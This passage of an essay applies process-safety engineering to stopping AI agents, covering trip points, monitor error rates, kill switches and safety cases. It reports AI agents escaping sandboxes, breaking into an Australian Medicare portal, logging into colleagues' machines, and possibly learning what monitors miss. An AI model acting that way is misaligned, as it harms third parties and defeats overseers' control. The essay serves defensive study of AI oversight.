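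Developers can also use the de-energise-to-trip principle. If an agent's credentials expire every few minutes unless a monitor renews them, the agent loses access when the monitor fails. OpenAI is working on a similar system that would end a test if on-call staff did not respond to an alert. These designs suit the first three deployments in the table, but if an agent runs the plant's cooling, losing access because the monitor failed could cause an accident.

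### Pausing a whole training run

The largest of the five responses is to stop every agent that shares a model or an environment. This is needed when one agent misbehaves because of a configuration error or something the model learned in training. These are systematic failures: every copy has the same fault, so stopping one leaves the rest exposed to the same failure. Stopping them all would be excessive if the cause were peculiar to one agent.

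OpenAI has paused training in this way twice. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the September pause as the second in three months. The problem, which came to light on 20 September, was that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

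Training and internal use resumed on 1 October. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to escape its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and moved its frontier training to an environment with stored web pages and no live internet. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains this approach. In process safety terms, the move changes the process itself, which the standards prefer to adding another protective function.

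The reset condition for the September pause was better than the one for the 7 July restart, because someone tested the repaired defences by attacking them before the agents went back to work. Even so, OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are difficult to exploit, or that the monitors would see agents using, could still exist.

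A paused training run is technically one of the easiest safe states to maintain, because the developer can store the model and continue later, and no customer depends on an unfinished model. The pressure to restart comes from the cost of idle computers and from competitors. An operator at a plant also has a financial reason to press the reset button, but the specification fixes the conditions for a reset in advance. A company that pays for the pause and decides when it ends needs equally firm conditions for restarting, preferably with an outsider to confirm that they have been met.

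Whether stopping is safe became a public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace of development and everyone may be worse off. Critics object that a promise to stop is most valuable in a close race, when the temptation to accept weak safeguards is greatest, and that every developer can use its competitors as an excuse to continue.

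The two sides are partly talking about different hazardous events. A pause prevents Anthropic's own unfinished models from causing harm, whatever other companies do. It might also make harm from another company's model more likely, just as closing the valves at Fukushima prevented a leak but blocked the cooling. The total risk depends on how much more dangerous the competitors are and how much a pause would help them, and nobody has measured either.

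The argument from competition also applies much more strongly to an open-ended halt to development, which could make a company lose its lead, than to a short stop after an incident. In September, OpenAI stopped its agents for 11 days after an escape, until the cause had been found and repaired. A developer could commit to the short stop in its specification and leave the open-ended halt to company policy or to governments, which can require competitors to stop as well.

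## Trip point, response time and failure probability for an AI system

The specification for the example agent now has a hazardous event, a demand and a safe state, but no trip point. The reactor's designers started from 180 °C, the temperature at which the vessel ruptures, and worked back to a trip point of 150 °C. Software has no known equivalent of the rupture temperature, so a developer has to choose what to measure and then justify the trip point.

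### Three possible trip points

The function could act on a rule about the agent's actions or on a classifier's score for each action. Developers' safety frameworks also contain thresholds for a model's capabilities, which look like trip points.

| | Rule on an action | Classifier score | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Connection to an address that is not on a list | Score above 0.8 | Model can break into well-defended systems unaided |
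| When it is measured | At every connection | At every action | For each new model, over weeks |
| What lies behind the value | The edge of the permitted network | A choice between missed attacks and false alarms | A judgement about when severe harm becomes possible |

The rule most closely resembles the reactor's thermometer. The list would contain the simulated network and the package server, and an attempt to reach any other address would trip the function. A connection by itself harms nobody, so the trip comes before the hazardous event, just as 150 °C comes before 180 °C. An address is either on the list or not, so there is no measurement error to subtract. However, an agent can do damage while contacting only listed addresses. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack exploited weaknesses in shared research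 infrastructure. In the example, an agent could break into the package server without tripping the function, because the server's address is permitted.

A classifier is a program, usually itself a trained model, that estimates how likely an action is to be unauthorised. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. They run at every token (the fragment of text a model produces at each step) and pass possible concerns to slower, more expensive automated investigators.

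Unlike a trip point of 150 °C, a trip point of 0.8 on a score does not correspond to a physical condition. Its meaning comes only from two error rates, the share of unauthorised actions that score below it and the share of harmless actions that score above it. Both rates depend on the examples used to measure them. If a new model works in a different style, behaviour that used to score 0.9 might score 0.6, and the function would stop reacting to it.

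### OpenAI's Critical cyber level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could introduce unprecedented new pathways. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level.

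A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on those flaws. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Neither condition contains a number, so someone has to judge whether the evidence meets it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company placed at this level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used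 two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The perfect score is the least informative of these results because it sets only a lower bound on the model's capability. The expert tests are better evidence, although generalising from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems takes some judgement.

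OpenAI allowed for this uncertainty by acting early. In August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and from 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It confirmed the level on 1 September. The reactor's engineers similarly lowered the trip point by 2 °C in case the thermometer read low.

The Critical level still cannot serve as the trip point of a safety function, because it describes what a model could do rather than what it is doing. On the reactor, it would correspond to the amount of reactive material in the vessel, which determines what protection the owner needs but does not show that the temperature is rising. Serious incidents can also happen below the Critical level. No model had that designation when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The example agent's function therefore needs the address rule, a classifier score or both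 for its trip point, and the capability level can help decide how reliable they must be.

### How long a stop takes

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to track, and one is that the harm should be "instantaneous or irremediable". A safety function can do little about such harm once it has begun. Even when harm is slower, the whole response has to fit into the time available, and OpenAI has published time limits for several of the steps.

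| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| From the monitoring system surfacing a concern to an alert | 30 minutes |
| For staff to establish that a highest-priority alert is false, or else pause the activity | 30 minutes |
| From the decision to stop a job to the end of model output | 35 seconds |

The two half-hour limits date from August. The last limit, 35 seconds, comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system, introduced in November 2026, for stopping models across the company's research computers. If every step used its full allowance, the response would take just over an hour. An agent that acted every two seconds would take about 1,800 actions in that time, only 17 in the last 35 seconds. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but that would shorten the worst case by just 1%.

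Many responses will be faster than this, since OpenAI describes the 30-minute alert as an aim and an alert may come immediately. The monitors on its released Astra models can also stop suspicious activity automatically.

The model's output stops, but CIOL points out that the research job using the model may keep running without new text from it. Stopping the output is therefore only one part of reaching the example's safe state.

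### Permissives

If harm follows an action at once, the function has to allow or block the action before it takes place. In process engineering, a permissive is a condition that must hold before something may start, and the specification lists permissives alongside the trips. On a fired heater, for example, the logic solver keeps the fuel valves shut until a fan has blown any leftover gas out of the furnace. The heater cannot start until the permissive is met, so a slow check delays production but does not make the heater less safe.

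Control Room includes a check of this kind, described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue before producing any output. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request, as in a de-energise-to-trip design. The 35-second delay arises because the software stores recent answers to cope with the volume of requests, so an old approval can remain in effect briefly after an order to stop.

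This permissive authorises the whole job, not each action. A job that began attacking another company would keep its approval until a person or a monitor withdrew it. To prevent the first harmful action, the function has to check each action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's auto-review does this for some commands. In one test, each task began just after auto-review had refused a command, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal. In the released products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), users of ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may have to review a flagged action. When another company's software is using the model, a flagged action stops the task.

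Requiring human approval for every action becomes expensive at scale. If each approval took one minute, a system that took a million actions a day would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If only irreversible actions needed approval, and one action in 1,000 was irreversible, two or three reviewers would be enough. They would still see mostly harmless requests and might start approving requests out of habit. The developer can reduce that risk by mixing in a few planted attacks and recording how many the reviewers catch.

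### The Australian Medicare portal

A case from June 2026 shows how far real response times can be from these limits. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

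| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
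| 24 September | The government announces the incident | 97 |

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The agent also created a small test file on the server. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

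A rule limiting which addresses the agent could contact would probably not have prevented this. The portal was an ordinary source of medical statistics, so the list of allowed addresses for that task might well have included it. The agent attacked through the content of a request, which made the server carry out the agent's instructions without an account or password. A one-hour response would also have been too slow, because the agent had the data within about an hour. The function could have kept the agent out only by examining each request before it was sent.

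The function could also have tripped earlier, by suspending any agent that tried to get data it was not allowed to have. The agent had made such an attempt before the break-in. But Marles said that the agent's contacts with other government sites appeared entirely normal, so it is unclear how easily a monitor could have distinguished that attempt from an ordinary failed request. Websites often refuse requests, and a trip on every refusal would stop a great deal of legitimate research.

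During the 83 days before OpenAI notified the agency, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it, which is a separate hazard. OpenAI took 54 days to find and document the incident in a review of billions of agent runs, and another 29 to email the agency. Faster monitoring could shorten the first period, but the second depends on who has to inform whom, and by when. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it waited for a day and a half. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the investigation will also examine why the government's own systems did not detect the break-in.

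A specification could treat these as two functions, one that checks requests before they leave and one that reports a break-in to the victim. The reporting function would mitigate the event, and its time limit could be hours or days. It would also need the right address for the victim's security staff, decided in advance.

### What a 1% miss rate means

Suppose a developer's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are unauthorised. A monitor misses 1% of the unauthorised actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

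- unauthorised actions missed = 100 × 0.01 = 1 a day
- false alarms = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 a day

The monitor also catches 99 unauthorised actions, so about one alarm in eleven is real. If staff spent ten minutes on each alarm, reading them all would need 23 people working full shifts. By comparison, the reactor's limit was one false trip in ten years.

Changing the trip point reduces one type of error but increases the other. The error rates in this table are invented, but real classifiers generally have the same tradeoff.

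| Score that trips the function | Unauthorised actions missed a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 100 |

A second, more detailed check of each alarm can help. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers that need little computing power, followed by investigators that need more. Suppose that with the score set at 0.8, the second check dismisses 99% of the false alarms but also 5% of the real ones. Staff then see about 104 alarms a day, nearly all of them real, and the number of missed actions rises from one to six. Requiring two thermometers to agree before a trip involves the same trade-off. The second check also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models being monitored.

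Making the agents safer also makes each alarm less likely to be real. If better training reduced unauthorised actions to ten a day, the original monitor would miss only one every ten days, but it would still raise 1,000 false alarms a day. Only one alarm in a hundred would then be real, so staff would have even less reason to take each one seriously.

On the low demand scale, a 1% chance of failure is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. With 100 demands a day, however, the function is in high demand mode, where even SIL 1 allows no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. To meet that limit, the monitor could miss only about one unauthorised action in 417,000. The comparison is rough, because the hourly scale is meant for equipment that breaks and stays broken until repaired, while a monitor that misses one action in a hundred is still working.

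### Published figures

Developers have published several figures that resemble monitor error rates but describe how often demands occur rather than how often a monitor catches them. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, in which people or programs try to talk a model out of its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These are the models' own refusal rates, and they concern misuse by people. In another test, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks along with decoy targets. Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

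OpenAI has tested a monitor more directly by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had earlier misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity. A failure probability cannot be calculated from "considerably more", and the severity depends on how one defines the hazardous event. In one missed case, the model had no good reason to log in to other machines belonging to the employee it worked for, or to try to log in to colleagues' machines, but it did both. The example agent's specification treats the developer's other computers as outside systems, so those logins would count as the hazardous event.

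False alarms are also poorly documented. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, but CIOL notes that the company has not disclosed how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops followed a false alert. An outsider cannot calculate how well such a monitor works without both error rates.

### How many trials a claim needs

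If a function fails on each demand with probability p, the chance that it survives n independent demands in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a developer needs enough trials that a function as bad as p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
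|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 470 |
| 0.005 | 600 | 950 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The reactor's target of 0.005 would take 600 trials. The best failure probability in SIL 3, 0.0001, would take 30,000.

A trial here means an unauthorised action that reaches the monitor, so a day with a million harmless actions and no alarms contains no trials. Real unauthorised actions are of limited use because the developer learns about a miss only if someone discovers it by other means, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal two months later. The developer therefore has to stage attacks. At 20 a day, 600 attacks would take a month and 30,000 would take more than four years.

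By then, the model would have changed many times. A developer who replaced it every three months could complete 1,800 trials on each version, enough to rule out failure probabilities of about 0.0017 or higher, but not lower ones. During training, the model changes continuously, so even a month of trials would cover a series of slightly different models.

The trials are tied to the model because a monitor's miss rate depends partly on the agent it watches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. Updating the agent can therefore raise the monitor's miss rate even if the monitor is unchanged. The reactor doesn't have this problem as long as the thermometer and the process stay the same.

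Trials also have to resemble the real work. Astra attacked none of OpenAI's decoys, but it did carry out supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation.

### Dependence between the agent and the monitor

The 3/p rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer writes 30 different attacks and makes 20 slightly altered versions of each. If the monitor catches either all versions of an attack or none, the 600 trials provide only as much evidence as 30 independent trials. They would rule out a failure probability of 10%, which is the upper limit of SIL 1 and outside the SIL 2 range.

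The agent and the monitor can also make the same mistake. If both come from the same family of models, both may misread an ambiguous instruction as permission. If this happened with 10% of unauthorised actions and the monitor missed 1% of the rest, it would miss about 11 actions a day instead of one. A monitor built from a different kind of model might share fewer of the agent's errors, but two models trained on much the same text could still have many in common.

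The failure probability also depends on whether the agent can keep trying. If the function only blocks each attempt it detects, an agent with a 1% chance of getting through each time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Suspending the agent at the first detection keeps the chance at 1%. The choice of safe state can therefore affect the failure probability more than a better classifier would.

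Finally, the agent may learn what the monitor misses. An agent that can see which of its attempts fail can avoid repeating them, so a miss rate measured on a fixed set of attacks no longer applies. Training can have the same effect, without any intention on the model's part, if it rewards written reasoning that looks innocent. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines therefore recommend hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score it. The monitors would still see the reasoning. This removes one way a model could learn to hide its plans, but a capable model could still work out that it is being monitored.

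### AI in the functional safety standards

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes according to how far functional safety methods can cover it. Existing functional safety standards can cover class I. Class II needs additional methods, but engineers can identify a sufficient set. For class III, nobody knows a sufficient set.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes. The scope of Part 1 covers class I software without further requirements, and class II software only with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a companion series of technical specifications. It provides no such route for class III. The draft of Part 3, which deals with software, is less clear because it mentions classes II and III alongside class I without stating the conditions.

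A note in the draft of Part 1 allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. Such a level would cover random failures of the chip but not attacks that the classifier misses, so a classifier with a 1% miss rate could run on a chip certified to SIL 3.

### Whether an AI system can carry a SIL

One view is that no system built on a large neural network can have a safety integrity level (SIL). Every SIL includes rules for avoiding mistakes in specification and design. A network learns its behaviour from data, so an assessor has no written design to check against the requirements. The 2003 text of IEC 61511 excluded AI from the general-purpose logic solvers it allowed in SIL 2 functions.

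The opposing view is that the AI does not need a SIL if a simple, verified function surrounds it. The model is then like the chemicals in the reactor, which cause demands but have no integrity level of their own. For the example agent, the function could be a gateway that blocks every destination that is not on the list. Its program can be about as short as the reactor's, and engineers can prove properties of it with the tools they already use for safety controllers.

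This argument works only for events that the gateway can recognise. Suppose 90% of unauthorised actions involve an unlisted address, and the gateway fails to block one in 10,000 of those. A classifier that misses 1% has to deal with the rest. The overall chance of a miss is:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

The classifier accounts for more than nine-tenths of this figure, so making the gateway ten times as reliable would barely lower it. If 99% of unauthorised actions involved an unlisted address, the figure would fall to 0.0002 with the same equipment. The developer therefore gains most by rearranging the work so that a simple rule can detect almost every violation. OpenAI's decision to train its frontier models without live internet access has this effect, because any outside connection is then a violation.

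Unlike chemicals, agents can attack the gateway. The draft of Part 1 requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis, but refers them to other standards for ways to protect against such actions. A second identical gateway would not help against an agent that had found a flaw in the first. A proof that the gateway's program has no such flaw would help more, as long as the proof also covered the computer that runs the program.

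The case for a simple surrounding function is the stronger one where the hazard can be reduced to something simple to measure, like an address. That case is weaker for a research agent that needs the open web. The agent could have sent its attack on the Medicare portal through a gateway with a perfect SIL 3 record, and no integrity level for the gateway would have applied to that event.

### Safety cases for training

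When developers cannot give a single number, they can still explain why they believe a system is safe enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases in decisions about development and deployment. For a safety function, the case would argue that the specification is adequate and present the evidence.

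On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

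The proposal recommends several measures that a process engineer would recognise, including live monitoring with high recall (catching a large share of misaligned actions) and tamper-proof records of what the agents did. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This is a sensible default, since the function would otherwise fail whenever the staff member responsible was asleep or overworked. It also makes the false alarm rate more important. With 1,000 false alarms a day, either staff would fall behind and the run would keep stopping, or they would acknowledge alerts without reading them. A safety case that claims high recall should therefore also state the false alarm rate.

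By November, OpenAI had put part of the proposal into practice. Control Room requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, so the safety case is a permissive. The September guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning, not the deployment of finished models.

Under the guidelines, several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review each case, and any one of them can veto the run. Like three thermometers that can each trip a reactor, the reviewers should rarely miss a danger if they judge independently. But they all work for the company that pays for a delay, and pressure to finish a model could affect them all at once. The draft of IEC 61508 addresses this kind of common cause by adding minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess a safety function. OpenAI's Safety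 and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, not the research organisation, may oversee the decisions, but a committee that reviews some cases gives less assurance than an outside assessor who has to approve each one.
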